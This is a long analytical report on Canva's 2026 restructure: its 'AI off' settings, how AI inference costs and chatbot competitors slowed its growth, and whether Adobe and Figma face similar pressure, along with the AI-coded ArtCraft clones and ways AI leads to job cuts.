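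Harper gives a good reason for Canva to keep investing, which is that taste, control and a consistent brand become more valuable once AI makes basic designs cheap. If many of Canva's casual users move to chatbots, professionals and their employers could become a larger share of its business. But Affinity brings in no money by itself, so it can make up for lost subscribers only if it leads enough companies to pay for Canva.

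### What the "AI off" switch does

Canva released the switch on 19 November, and Creative Bloq reported it the next day. The switch consists of two settings, both free, which users on the Free and Pro plans can change at any time. *Canva libera controles para ocultar recursos de IA generativa* (2026), from the Brazilian technology site TecStudio, explains in full how they work.

The first setting hides the generative AI tools throughout Canva. According to gen-ai.news' *Canva Adds Toggle to Disable Generative AI Features* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, these include Magic Expand, which extends a photo beyond its original edges, and image generation through Canva's chatbot. The tools stay on unless the user turns them off.

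The second setting reduces how much AI content people see when they search Canva's library of templates and graphics or get recommendations from it. It doesn't change designs they have already made. Canva told users that it generated a small part of the library itself with AI, such as abstract backgrounds and illustrated graphics. Collins (2026) warns in *You can now turn off AI content and features on Canva* that the setting doesn't catch everything. Canva presumably knows which images it generated, but AI work from elsewhere may be harder to recognise.

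Two well-known AI tools keep working with the switch off. Background Remover cuts out the subject of a photo, and Magic Grab lets users select an object in a photo and move it. Canva reasons that both tools edit existing material and create nothing new. gen-ai.news considers this distinction partly a matter of definition, because both tools rely on AI to identify which pixels belong to an object. Canva's case is weaker for Magic Grab, because moving an object in an ordinary photo leaves a hole that the software has to fill.

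The distinction is still useful because many designers who object to AI pictures are happy to let software cut out images, and a switch that removed every tool with AI in it would make Canva much more tiresome to use. But "AI off" is too strong a name for a switch that leaves some AI tools on. The title *Canva will let users switch off most generative AI* (Washenko, 2026) is more accurate.

The Design Tools' *Canva's AI Kill Switch* (2026) calls Canva's new settings the first working off switch for generative AI in a major design tool that relies heavily on AI. However, Canva had already built much of this for organisations. TecStudio reports that administrators of business, team and education accounts had similar controls, which the company then extended to individuals. Canva probably did not design the settings in response to the cuts, since it released them only 15 days later.

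### How far it answers artists' objections

The warmest welcome on record came from Foley, a journalist rather than an artist. The Israeli technology writer Langerman (2026), in *Canva משיקה את AI Controls*, reports that Canva acted on requests from creators who wanted to design without AI or limit its role. Canva hasn't published how many people asked, and nobody will know for some time how many use the settings.

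The switch solves the problem for an illustrator who only finds AI buttons irritating, but it does almost nothing for one who is losing work to AI images. Whatever the illustrator's own settings, a café owner who used to commission her can leave the AI on and generate the picture herself.

The library setting could help some artists financially. Langerman writes that it makes work by human designers and illustrators more prominent, and that they are paid when their work is used. But customers have to look for the setting, and those who care enough to do so may already have been avoiding AI pictures. The effect would be much larger if Canva favoured human work for everyone.

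Professionals also worry about their work being labeled as AI-generated. Design programs can record the use of AI in a file's metadata, the information stored with the picture, and social networks may then show a label. In November, according to gen-ai.news, The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to install the latest version of Photoshop, because its new AI features can mark photos as AI-generated without the photographer noticing. A false label could damage a photojournalist's reputation even if she had made only a routine correction.

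Canva tries to avoid this by leaving the AI label off files when people use only Background Remover or Magic Grab. That protects someone who cuts a product out of its background for an online shop. But someone could also use Magic Grab to move a person across a news photo, which a picture editor would object to far more than a tidied background, and the file would still carry no AI label. The absence of a label therefore doesn't prove that a photo is free of misleading edits.

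Some users object to how Canva uses their data, which the company handles through separate settings. The University of Edinburgh's *Creating OERs & Canva Gen AI Features*, a guide for people who make free teaching materials, explains that Canva uses general activity to improve its AI features unless users turn this off in their privacy settings. The Phoblographer, a photography site, found the setting already on in a new account and complained that Canva hadn't properly told users about it. The article is undated and may describe an older version of Canva. It also quotes Canva's assurance that general activity does not include private designs. A second setting controls whether AI can learn from a user's content. Someone who hides the AI tools to avoid contributing to them may also want to check these settings.

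### A real choice, or a way to keep professionals

One reading is that Canva is giving professionals a real choice about AI. They can use Affinity without paying for AI, and they can hide the generative tools in Canva itself. The new settings are free, and the September update also included much that has nothing to do with AI. *Massive Canva update aims to "automate the tedious, keep the craft"* (Coggan, 2026) reported on more than 100 new features that Canva presented that month under the slogan quoted in the headline. Scene Decomposition fits that slogan well.

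The other reading is that Canva wants to keep professionals from leaving while it puts most of its effort into AI. The evidence that AI comes first is strong. Canva rebuilt its main product around it in April, although it later slowed the rollout. Forrester's *Canva Recasts Itself As An AI Platform For Enterprise Work*, an analysis for business customers, treats the overhaul as a change in what kind of company Canva is. Langerman's article links to news of Canva Craft, Canva's own new model for making images and designs. Obrecht's remark to Fortune about disrupting Canva is also hard to reconcile with a plan in which AI is optional.

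Canva reports that people have used its AI tools more than 38 billion times. That is about 150 uses for each of the 250 million monthly users it had in April, though the total covers several years and includes many people who have since left. With this much use, Canva won't treat AI as a minor part of its business. But the total may include tools such as Background Remover, so it doesn't measure how much people want AI to make pictures for them.

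The second reading fits the record better as an account of Canva's priorities. But a company can offer a real choice for selfish reasons, and designers who turn off the tools benefit whatever its motive. The switch is also cheap to provide. It may even save Canva a little money, since each AI request has a cost, but the people who turn AI off were probably not making many requests.

Some of Canva's decisions in 2027 will be weak evidence of whether it respects professionals' views on AI or merely wants their colleagues' subscriptions. It would probably keep Affinity free in either case, because free software attracts professionals. New AI features would not show which reading is right either.

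A cheaper Pro plan without generative AI would be much better evidence for the first reading. Subscribers who turn the tools off now still pay for a plan that includes them, and a lower price would show that Canva was willing to give up some revenue to respect their choice. Canva could also ask new users at sign-up whether they want generative AI. Many people never open their settings, so this would probably affect more users than the current switch does.

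Professionals will have good reason to trust Canva with Affinity if the 2027 updates add as many ordinary drawing, photo and layout tools as version 3.3 did, and those tools remain free. But if nearly every important addition requires a premium plan because it uses some AI, the free program will slowly become a demo of the paid one.

Switching AI off could become less practical as Canva moves more of its product into conversation with an AI. The switch works well today because people can still do most things by hand. If Canva released a new way to resize a campaign for ten countries in 2027, and it worked only through the chatbot, a designer with AI turned off couldn't use it. After a few more releases like that, she would have to choose between turning AI back on and using an older, less capable version of Canva. Canva could let professionals keep AI off without losing these features by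 building manual ways to do the same jobs, but that would cost money and serve a minority of its users.

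## Whether AI costs or AI competitors slowed Canva's growth

In early August 2026, three months before the restructure, Canva told investors that its growth was slowing because it had held back the release of new AI features, which had become so popular that they cost too much to run. The same week, two reporters learned of a second problem, that some users had started making their designs in ChatGPT instead. Canva can reduce its AI costs by finding cheaper models, but it has very little control over how good chatbots become at design.

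### The August downgrade

Canva's revenue grew 25.2% from a year earlier to US$921.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Canva's backers cut $7.1bn from its valuation* (Dina, 2026). That was below the company's internal guidance.

Investors were more worried about the trend. Revenue had grown 38% in 2025, according to the start-up newsletter Overnight Success (2026), and Canva had signalled 30% for 2026 before it cut the forecast to about 20%, so Canva had expected some slowdown even if the AI launch went well. The new forecast also implied that growth would keep falling. If revenue rose about 25% in the first half of the year, it would need to rise only 15% or 16% in the second half to reach 20% overall.

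The second-quarter figures suggest that Canva's revenue in 2025 was around US$3 billion, so the cut of ten percentage points in growth would amount to about US$300 million. It would be US$400 million if based on the US$4 billion in annualised revenue that Canva reported for the end of that year.

Within two weeks, Blackbird and Airtree, two of Canva's longest-standing investors, cut their estimate of the private company's value from US$42 billion to US$34.9 billion. Canva's internal estimate, which sets the price at which employees can sell their shares, had fallen further over the past year, from US$38.9 billion to US$31 billion. Xinhua's November figure of US$30.6 billion, converted from Australian dollars, was probably the same internal estimate at a different exchange rate.

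The downgrade also seems to have delayed Canva's plan to list its shares. Blackbird had told its investors that Canva would be ready to list on the Nasdaq in the second half of 2026, but State of AI's *AI Cost Canva $7 Billion and Its 2026 Listing* (2026) cites reports that now point to 2027. Investors' valuations are poor evidence of what went wrong, because concern about either AI costs or ChatGPT could lead an investor to value Canva at US$35 billion.

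### Why AI makes each user more expensive

Canva spends almost nothing when a user makes one more ordinary design, but it pays for every AI request. Derek Hernandez, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in *AI was supposed to power Canva's next act* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that "AI is making SaaS no longer a zero marginal cost solution." Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more customer, or of serving the same customer again.

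Hernandez compared training an AI model to building a truck, and inference (answering requests) to fueling and repairing it. A company that rents a model avoids most of the cost of training it but pays for every request.

Suppose an AI task costs Canva five cents and a subscriber pays about US$15 a month. If the subscriber makes 20 requests a month, Canva spends a dollar, which it can easily afford. At 300 requests, the AI alone costs as much as the subscription. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company that charges a fixed price has to worry about its heaviest users.

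Free users are a bigger worry. Overnight Success reported that more than 75 million people were using Canva AI each month, while Canva had reported just over 31 million paying subscribers earlier in the year. Even if every subscriber used the AI, about 44 million people were probably using it without paying. At five cents a task and ten tasks each a month, they would cost Canva US$22 million a month. According to Dong Jing's *AI应用公司毛利故事遭遇首次"体检"*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, Cliff Obrecht told colleagues that free users had cost very little to serve before AI, but that the cost had then risen sharply.

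Canva had some warning, since it was already among the world's most used AI products before it launched Canva AI 2.0. Obrecht understood the risk, saying at the April launch, "We have to own our models" (Gordon, 2026, *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools*). Canva already had some of its own, which it claimed were 17 to 30 times cheaper than comparable frontier models, Capital Brief reported. But Dong Jing writes that Canva's own models were not ready in time for the rollout. In August the company was still moving work to them from OpenAI's and Google's models, so it had launched its most ambitious AI product while paying other companies for much of the AI.

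### How high costs can reduce revenue growth

The Information's *Figma, Canva Showing Growing Pains of AI Pivot* reports that high AI costs slowed Canva's revenue growth by leading the company to delay an AI rollout that it had expected to bring in paying subscribers.

Canva usually wins subscribers by letting people use a free version until they want more. If, for example, it gave 100 free users a trial of the new AI at a cost of US$2 each and one of them subscribed, it would spend US$200 to gain roughly US$130 in the first year, a loss of about US$70. If the AI became 90% cheaper, the same trial would cost US$20 and leave Canva about US$110 ahead. A company facing the higher cost has good reason to wait, even though waiting means fewer new subscribers.

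Perkins gave much the same account in Osmonbekov's article. She wrote that demand had "significantly exceeded" Canva's expectations, which confirmed that people wanted the features but also showed that "we needed to reduce the cost of completing an AI task" before offering them widely. Canva therefore slowed the rollout while it rebuilt the system behind the features.

In September, John reported in Creative Bloq that Cameron Adams advised looking beyond the biggest AI models. That fits Perkins's view, quoted in Novaknown's *Canva Hits 1,271 Jobs After Its Users Drifted to ChatGPT* (2026), that Canva had been "relying too heavily on frontier models". But both founders speak for Canva, and too much demand is a more flattering explanation than losing customers to a rival. Hernandez suggested that another motive for the delay was to protect Canva's profits before it sells shares to the public.

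The delay could plausibly account for the whole downgrade. Canva had planned AI subscriptions costing up to US$100 a month. If half a million customers had moved from a US$15 plan to a US$100 one in May, they would have brought in about US$340 million more by the end of December, roughly the amount Canva cut from its forecast. Nobody outside Canva knows how many upgrades it was counting on. But the delay can't explain why Canva had already expected growth to fall from 38% to 30%, because it made that forecast assuming the rollout would go ahead.

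### What a 90% saving is worth

Perkins said Canva had cut its cost per task by nearly 90% since April. She also said people using Canva AI were creating three times as many designs as they had with the previous version, which offsets part of the saving.

Suppose Canva paid US$100 for 100 tasks, or US$1 each. If the cost per task fell to 10 cents and the number of designs tripled, with tasks rising in step, Canva would pay US$30 for 300 tasks, 70% less than before. But tasks may rise faster than designs, because Canva AI 2.0 works by conversation, and someone might ask for a poster, then a warmer background, then a shorter headline. If each design also took four times as many tasks as before, Canva would pay US$120 for 1,200 tasks, more than it paid at the start.

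Perkins's two figures also have different starting points. She measured the saving from the launch of Canva AI 2.0, but compared the number of designs with that of the older version, which may have been much cheaper to run. If each task in the old version cost 20 cents, 100 tasks would have cost US$20, and the new bill of US$30 would be 50% higher than before the launch, despite the 90% saving.

A full rollout would raise Canva's AI bill again by adding more users. The number of tasks could grow tenfold before it cancelled out a 90% saving. Blackbird's Rick Baker said the saving made AI workable for Canva on a large scale, according to State of AI. He was relying on Canva's own figure, and his firm owns a large stake in Canva.

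Canva kept working on the problem in the autumn. On 22 October it released Craft, which *Canva launches Craft* (Hale, 2026) describes as the company's first publicly available image generation model. A week later it announced Brush, a model for editing existing designs. Brush reads a design's content and structure, writes and runs a small piece of code to change it, and checks the result before deciding what to do next. It can change one heading in a slide deck without altering the rest.

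Canva built its AI editing model, Brush, on an open-source model, so it doesn't need to rent a frontier model for editing. Canva says Brush completes ordinary edits 69% faster than its previous design agent, at 46% lower cost per task (商傳媒, *Canva推Brush AI編輯模型 瞄準設計精準化與成本效益*, 2026). In late October, however, Brush was still a test version for Pro subscribers, so not all Canva users had access to it.

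### General AI tools as competitors

The best evidence that users switched from Canva to ChatGPT comes from The Information's *Canva Hits AI Speedbump on Costs, ChatGPT Competition*, published on 6 August. In April, OpenAI released an image model that was better at making useful designs such as posters. Canva then noticed more of its users turning to ChatGPT, according to a person with knowledge of the situation.

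This claim comes from one unnamed source, and the article gives no number of users. Still, the source was describing what Canva itself had noticed, which is worth more than an outsider's guess. Canva can easily see when someone stops making posters, though it would need something like a survey to learn where that person went.

Even when customers switch, Canva's revenue may not fall for some time. Someone who renewed an annual plan in March and moved to ChatGPT in May may not cancel until the following March.

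Other AI companies were entering Canva's market. In April Anthropic launched Claude Design, which makes quick visuals, slides and one-page documents. In May Google announced Pics, a tool for people such as teachers and small business owners to make invitations, social media graphics and marketing materials from a written request (Appetizer Mobile, 2026). Canva had become popular with many of the same people, for many of the same jobs.

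Pics removes even the little learning that Canva requires. Users can describe the change they want, so they don't have to know about layers or selection tools, according to TechRadar's *Google is quietly building an AI version of Canva inside Workspace*. They can ask for several changes at once and go back to an earlier version if the result is worse. Pics also works inside Google Docs and Slides, so a school secretary can add a picture to a newsletter without opening another program.

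Google includes Pics in its US$19.99-a-month AI Pro plan and in several business plans. Someone who wants only a design tool would pay less for Canva Pro, at about US$15. But a company already on one of those business plans gets Pics at no extra charge and may question paying for Canva as well. State of AI points out that Google also owns the image model and the chips it runs on, so it doesn't pay an outside supplier for each picture.

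Pics can't have caused much of the slowdown Canva reported in August, because Google made it generally available only on 1 September. Pics could matter more in 2027.

Microsoft launched a similar rival, Designer, in October 2022 and made it largely free to people with a Microsoft account. Canva's annual recurring revenue still rose from about US$1 billion to US$4 billion over the next few years. Designer could also generate images, though State of AI argues that Pics is different because it generates them inside the document, whereas Designer mainly offered another template editor. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that image models in 2022 often misspelled the words on a poster, so they were much less of a threat to Canva.

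Chatbots can also bring Canva customers. Its tools work inside ChatGPT and Claude, and users had held more than 26 million conversations with Canva in ChatGPT by October 2025, according to eMarketer's *Canva reframes design suite as AI-first infrastructure for brands*. In February 2026 Obrecht still described chatbots as a source of new customers. But those conversations took place before OpenAI released its April model, and people have less reason to click through to Canva when a chatbot can make good posters itself.

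### What each explanation predicts

Canva AI 2.0, OpenAI's better image model and Claude Design all arrived in April 2026, so the timing of a slowdown over the following months does little to show whether AI costs or AI competitors caused it. Canva's own records could show this, but the company has published only some of the relevant figures.

| Measure | If AI costs were the main cause | If substitution was the main cause | What is public |
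|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | AI use rises quickly and other use holds up | Fewer people open Canva, especially for quick jobs such as flyers | 75 million monthly AI users in August; a reported fall of 12 million in total monthly users |
| Cancellations | Little change | A rise, partly delayed until annual plans end | No figures |
| New subscribers | Fewer upgrades among people still waiting for the new AI | Fewer upgrades even among people who have it | Just over 31 million subscribers early in 2026, but no later total |
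| Margins | Lower, unless Canva limits access to AI | Little change in the cost of serving each remaining customer | Positive free cash flow, but no profit margins |

The figures for AI use favour the cost explanation, since they show that people were using the new features. But they don't rule out users switching to AI competitors, because a marketing team could make three times as many designs in Canva while thousands of occasional users stopped using it. In September, *Canva's productivity push is starting to gain traction* (Gordon, 2026) reported that Canva's users had made 4.5 billion presentations and 1.4 billion documents. Those are running totals, which would rise even if fewer people used Canva each month.

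Canva says this is its ninth year in a row of positive free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investments, so AI has not pushed it into losing cash. Gary Tian, a finance professor at Macquarie University, warned in IT Brief Australia that the cost of AI features could reduce Canva's margins. Outsiders would need the margins for early 2026 and for the months after the launch to see whether it has.

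The reported loss of users is the most important figure for the argument that customers replaced Canva with AI competitors. Novaknown attributes the figure to the Australian Financial Review, along with a claim that Canva's annualised revenue had been flat all year. Novaknown argues that costs can't explain these results, because Canva had largely solved its cost problem by August.

Cheaper AI would not have raised sales right away. Canva had reduced the cost of each task by August, but it still had to release the features, let people try them and persuade some of them to pay. Not all the customers who would have upgraded in June did so in September. Brush was still in testing in late October, so the effects of the delay could easily have lasted into November.

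Novaknown's case is stronger on the fall in monthly users. Holding back a new feature gives people less reason to upgrade, but it shouldn't make many of them stop using the templates they already have. If the fall is real and lasting, high AI costs are not enough to explain what happened to Canva. The fall would be about 4.5% if measured from the 265 million monthly users that Canva reported early in the year. However, Canva is popular with students, so comparing a school month with a holiday month could exaggerate the loss. It would be fairer to compare the same month in two different years.

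The claim of flat revenue and a forecast of 20% growth can both be true. For example, a company's quarterly revenue could rise from US$700 million to US$740 million, US$800 million and US$860 million in one year, then stay at US$920 million throughout the next. Its annual revenue would grow by almost 19%, even though its quarterly revenue stopped growing after the first quarter of the second year. If Canva is in that position, its reported growth will shrink quickly in 2027. Canva's annualised figures need careful reading because the company probably doesn't calculate them by multiplying quarterly revenue by four. Four times its second-quarter revenue is about US$3.7 billion, less than the annualised US$4 billion it reported for the end of 2025.

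On this evidence, AI costs are the better-supported explanation for the August downgrade. Canva's executives gave investors that reason at the time, and it is clear how expensive AI could delay a rollout and reduce new subscriptions. But State of AI goes too far in saying that losing customers to rivals had nothing to do with the write-down. The Information had reported the move to ChatGPT eight days before the investors lowered their valuations. Losing customers to rivals probably contributed, and if the number of users keeps falling, it will matter more than the cost of AI, which Canva is already reducing.

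Canva could learn more by comparing people who got the new AI early with similar people who had to wait. If the first group subscribed at a healthy rate and the second did not, the delay caused most of the slowdown. If both groups lost interest at about the same rate, a faster rollout would not have helped much.

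## Whether Adobe and other design software companies face the same pressure

Canva's slowdown alone is weak evidence about a whole industry, because much of it came from an AI launch that cost too much to run. Foley's wider warning relies on Adobe, whose share price has fallen and whose programs an engineer has tried to copy with AI. But Adobe's revenue is still growing, and revenue at Figma, which makes software that teams use to design apps and websites, is growing much faster. Investors clearly fear that AI will hurt both companies, but neither company's results yet show a loss of business.

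### Where the "SaaS-pocalypse" came from

The panic among technology investors began outside design. At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, including one that reviewed contracts and drafted non-disclosure agreements. Investors wiped US$285 billion off the value of technology companies in the 24 hours after that plug-in appeared, according to *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026). Jeffrey Favuzza, a strategist at the investment firm Jefferies, called the rout the "SaaSpocalypse".

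The Australian Computer Society reported that an index of large American software companies fell about 8% in a week. The losers it listed included Atlassian, Salesforce, SAP and Workday, none of which mainly sells design software. A plug-in for lawyers is not evidence about demand for Photoshop, and the concern about design companies came from a more general argument about what AI could do to any software company.

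Foley warns about chatbots that make the finished design and about AI-written replacements for the program. He leaves out a third danger, that AI lets fewer people do the same work. That hurts any company that charges per user, and it may be the hardest threat for a software company to resist.

Suppose an agency pays for 50 designers to use Adobe's software, and AI lets 35 of them do all the work. The agency drops 15 subscriptions, and Adobe loses 30% of that account even though the remaining designers are happy with Photoshop. Better AI features could increase the loss by helping the agency manage with even fewer people. Or the agency might win more work at lower prices and keep all 50, depending on how much more design its clients want once it gets cheaper.

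The sell-off reflected two fears about AI that could both come true. Investors were marking down the companies that build data centres, in case AI didn't earn enough, and software companies, in case AI replaced them. Some people think this made no sense. Dubach, taking up a point from the Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya, writes in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* that both fears can't be right. However, if competition makes AI very cheap, the owners of data centres will earn poor returns, and customers will have even more reason to use AI instead of paying for a software subscription. Foley's remark about Chinese companies selling similar models for less describes the beginning of that fall in prices.

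### Adobe's share price and its results

Foley wrote in Creative Bloq that Adobe's shares had fallen by around 25% in a year and over 60% in five years. The one-year figure is in line with Insider Monkey's *Adobe (ADBE) Is Down About 31% This Year*, which measures the fall from January 2026 instead of November 2025.

The five-year figure depends heavily on its starting date. In November 2021 technology shares were near the top of a boom, and Adobe's reached a record of almost US$690. By the end of September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they had fallen 60% to about US$275. They climbed back above US$600 in late 2023, when many investors expected generative AI to help Adobe, and later fell again. The five-year comparison therefore mixes the end of the 2021 boom with more recent worries about AI, and Foley would have done better to rely on the one-year fall.

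Adobe's revenue was US$6.76 billion in the quarter from June to August 2026, 13% more than a year earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Adobe reports solid Q3, tops 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Profit rose only about 3%, to US$1.83 billion from the US$1.77 billion in AP's *Adobe* (2025). One-off costs can distort a single quarter's profit, but one would also expect slow profit growth from a company spending heavily on AI.

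Adobe's subscription revenue from creative and marketing professionals grew 13% from a year earlier, while revenue from business professionals and consumers grew 16%. If chatbots were taking away customers who just want a quick flyer, the loss should appear first in the second group, which is growing faster. But that group also includes Acrobat customers, who pay to edit PDFs, and growth in revenue from them could be offsetting a loss of customers who make flyers.

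Adobe also reported a billion monthly users. That total includes people on free accounts, so it doesn't show whether the number of paying subscribers is rising. Revenue is an imperfect guide too, because Adobe can raise its prices. Ernie Smith complains in Tedium's *What ArtCraft’s Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026) that it has kept doing so. If 100 people pay US$50 a month, a company takes in US$5,000. If it raises the price to US$60 and five of them leave, it takes in US$5,700, which is 14% more.

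Adobe's AI sales are growing quickly from a small base. The company separately reports "AI-first" revenue, which comes from products built around AI, such as its image generator Firefly. Adobe (2025) put this at more than US$250 million a year in September 2025, and Adobe (2026) at more than US$500 million in June 2026. By September it had grown 150% in a year, which implies at least US$625 million. That is about 2% of Adobe's US$27.5 billion in recurring revenue. AI-first products also account for roughly an eighth of the company's growth over the year. Most of the growth still comes from older products, so AI has not wrecked that business, but the new AI products are far too small to replace it.

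Good results have not helped Adobe's shares much. In June, the company beat analysts' forecasts and raised its own, but its shares fell 9% to US$198 the next day (Moadel, 2026, *Adobe Tumbles 9% on CFO Exit, Downgrades*). The finance chief was leaving, and several analysts had lowered their ratings. *Adobe postQ* (Garg, 2026) found lingering doubts about how much money Adobe would make from AI.

StockStory's *Why Adobe (ADBE) Shares Are Sliding Today* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley downgraded Adobe's shares in July because it worried that the company's new free services would eat into subscriptions, that its leadership was unsettled, and that it was putting AI spending ahead of profit. The bank also mentioned competition from new companies built entirely on AI. Foley makes only this last argument, although Adobe might not be giving so much away if it had fewer rivals. Adobe has since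 settled the leadership question, with Anil Chakravarthy taking over as chief executive on 1 December.

### Figma's faster growth and steeper fall

Figma's share price has diverged even further from its results. Fortune (2026) reported that the shares went above US$140 soon after the company listed in 2025, then fell to about US$23 by February 2026, even though revenue had just grown 40% in a year. On 5 November they were at US$18.73, around 87% below the peak and about 43% below the US$33 at which Figma sold them when it listed.

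Figma's year-on-year revenue growth sped up to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was US$370.1 million (Figma, 2026). Growth slowed to about 43% in the third quarter, with revenue of US$391.4 million and earnings of 10 cents a share, according to Williams (2026) in *Figma (NYSE:FIG) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.32 EPS*. The results beat analysts' forecasts, but the shares fell 10% the next day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Figma Drops 10% After Filing Q3 2026 Results With the SEC* (2026).

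Figma's most useful number for testing the "SaaS-pocalypse" is its net dollar retention rate, which was 136% in the second quarter. For every US$100 customers had been spending with Figma a year earlier, they were now spending US$136, even counting those who had cut back or left. Figma said these customers had bought more seats (paid user accounts) as well as more AI. If AI were already letting design teams shrink, the number of seats should be falling. But the rate covers only customers who spend more than US$10,000 a year, so freelancers and tiny companies could be leaving without affecting it.

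Figma shares Canva's problem with the cost of AI but charges for AI differently. It sells credits, so customers who use a lot of AI pay more. At its higher-spending customers, the number of people using credits each week grew by nearly 50%, according to EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices* (2026). Figma also doubled the share of work that goes to its own model, much as Canva has been trying to do. But it is now giving customers more AI for the same price, which will reduce its margins unless its costs fall too. In *FIG Stock Could Surprise Wall Street*, Jadeja (2026) thinks the margins could determine whether investors are right to sell the shares.

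| | Adobe | Figma |
|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter | June to August 2026 | July to September 2026 |
| Revenue | US$6.76 billion, up 13% | US$391 million, up about 43% |
| Earnings per share | US$4.62 | US$0.10 |
| AI sales | At least US$625 million a year, up 150% | No separate total; weekly credit users up nearly 50% at bigger customers |
| Share price in early November | Down about 25% in a year | Down about 87% from its 2025 peak |

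Canva was growing nearly twice as fast as Adobe in the spring, but its growth rate was falling quickly. Adobe's growth rate has held up, and Figma's was rising until the autumn. Neither company has had a downgrade comparable to Canva's in August.

### The AI-written copy of Adobe's programs

The AI-written Adobe alternative that Foley mentions without naming in his Canva article is almost certainly ArtCraft, which he had tested three weeks earlier in Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones*. Brandon Thomas, a software engineer, made it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 because he was fed up with Adobe's subscription prices and cancellation fees. In early October he released free alternatives to seven Adobe programs, including PhotoCraft for Photoshop, VectorCraft for Illustrator and DesignCraft for InDesign. Within days he added versions of Word, Excel and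 PowerPoint.

Some of these programs are already useful. *ArtCraft review* (Popular AI, 2026) found PhotoCraft good enough for basic and moderate photo editing, and VectorCraft for ordinary vector work. Smith was editing a picture within a couple of minutes and could imagine using the suite to make a zine or open old files without paying Adobe. The apps take up about 50 megabytes at most, compared with several gigabytes for Adobe's, and they run on Linux, which Adobe has largely ignored.

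These programs struggle with harder work. Popular AI found that the programs for page layout and motion graphics offer many familiar commands but fail at core professional tasks. DesignCraft couldn't find Smith's fonts until he installed an update released minutes earlier. The biggest weakness for professionals is exchanging complicated PSD files, Photoshop's own format, with Photoshop users.

This and the claim on ArtCraft's *PhotoCraft* page that 134 of 135 real files were opened and saved without a single byte changing can both be right. A program can preserve parts of a file that it doesn't understand, as long as nobody edits them. Problems arise when a designer needs to change one of those parts.

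Thomas had expected to match Adobe almost completely within a month, but then told Hacker News users that ArtCraft was not "anywhere close to ready", according to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026). The project's roadmap rates PhotoCraft as 45% ready for real work and estimates that matching Photoshop would take another 2,300 to 4,100 hours of AI work. Ten AI agents running day and night could complete those hours in 10 to 17 days. The estimate is probably too low, since many faults appear only when people use the software for real jobs, but it suggests that much of what is missing could arrive in months rather than years.

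Foley is therefore fair to say that ArtCraft works "to an extent". Even a finished version might not do Adobe much harm. Adobe already competes with capable free programs, including Affinity, and its revenue still grew by 13%. A free program also needs someone to fix it when a new version of Windows breaks it, and a company with 500 designers will want to know who will do that.

### Why professionals may stay

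Professionals switch, Harper writes, when the alternative handles their files, fits their workflow and doesn't feel like a toy. Adobe has an advantage because requests for PSD files are routine. A freelance retoucher who leaves Photoshop still has to send files to an agency, which passes them to a printer, and she gets the blame if a layer goes missing. Switching might save her a few hundred dollars a year, but one spoiled print run could cost far more.

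Figma's customers depend on one another even more, because they work in the same files. A bank's app may have 400 screens built from one shared set of buttons and menus, so changing a button once changes it everywhere. A chatbot can draw an attractive new screen, but the team still has to rebuild it from the bank's own parts before anyone can use it. The bank also wants the right shade of blue, the current logo and a record of who approved what. Chakravarthy sells Adobe's AI to large companies partly on "governed workflow execution", which roughly means that the AI has to follow rules like these.

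Some design work has to be much more exact than a poster for a school fair. The text on a medicine box, for example, has to sit within a millimetre of its place and clear of the folds, and the printer may need separate layers for special inks.

Adobe also benefits from offering some business customers protection against copyright claims over images they make with Firefly. ArtCraft can't offer this, but OpenAI and Google offer similar protection to some of their business customers, so it gives Adobe more of an advantage over a free copy than over a chatbot.

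Most of these reasons apply much more to professionals and large organisations than to the occasional users who made Canva popular, which is a good reason to expect Adobe and Figma to lose fewer customers to chatbots than Canva does. However, file formats may not protect Adobe for long, because AI is getting good at writing the software that reads them. Customers who stay may also need fewer seats. The agency that cut its designers from 50 to 35 could keep using Photoshop and still cancel 15 subscriptions.

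### What share prices can show, and what to watch

A share price reflects what investors think a company will earn over many years. At July's price of US$227.55, Adobe's shares cost only about nine times the adjusted earnings it forecasts for this year. Investors usually pay more for a company growing at 13%, so many of them must think its profits could shrink. They may be right, and a share price can fall long before revenue does because customers on annual contracts take time to leave. But share prices also move when a finance chief resigns or when investors sell all their software shares. Even if investors do expect lower profits, the price doesn't indicate whether they expect chatbots, free copies or smaller design teams to be the cause.

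Sirois (2026), in *AI Cannibalization Is Hitting Salesforce and Adobe In Very Different Ways*, noted in October that Adobe and Salesforce had both beaten forecasts, yet Adobe had lost nearly a third of its value in 2026 while Salesforce had held up. Investors evidently no longer treated all software companies alike and saw Adobe as one of the more exposed. This gives some support to Foley's worry about creative software in particular, but it shows only what investors believe.

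Figma's retention rate is one of the first places to look for a real decline. A fall from 136% to 120% would be unremarkable for a growing company, but a rate below 100% would mean that existing customers were spending less. The equivalent at Adobe would be a drop in growth among creative professionals from 13% to 3% or 4%, especially if prices were still rising. A decline at only one of them could have causes specific to that company, as Canva's trouble partly did. If both declined within the same few quarters, Foley's warning about the whole industry would look sound.

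The warning would look much weaker if both companies finished 2027 with more paying users and steady margins. By then chatbots will be considerably better at design than when Foley wrote, so customers who were going to switch to them would have had ample opportunity to do so.

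## What the cuts do and do not show about jobs

Commentators on Canva's restructure often group people who build design software, such as Canva's engineers and product managers, with people who design for a living, such as freelance illustrators. A few people belong to both groups, including the designers of Canva's own menus and buttons, but the two groups mostly work for different employers, and AI threatens their jobs in different ways. The restructure affects software workers directly, but it is much weaker evidence about the market for illustration.

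### Three ways AI can lead to job cuts

AI can lead a company to cut jobs by replacing workers, using up money or changing which skills the company needs. Replacement is the most familiar of these. If AI answers seven in ten customer emails, a company can manage with a smaller support team.

On the budget route, the company spends so much on running or developing AI that it has less left for salaries. AI does none of the departing workers' jobs, and the company may cut people whose work still needs doing. On the skills route, the company wants people with different skills. It might let go of a specialist in one part of its payment system and hire an engineer who can build whole features with AI, leaving the headcount unchanged.

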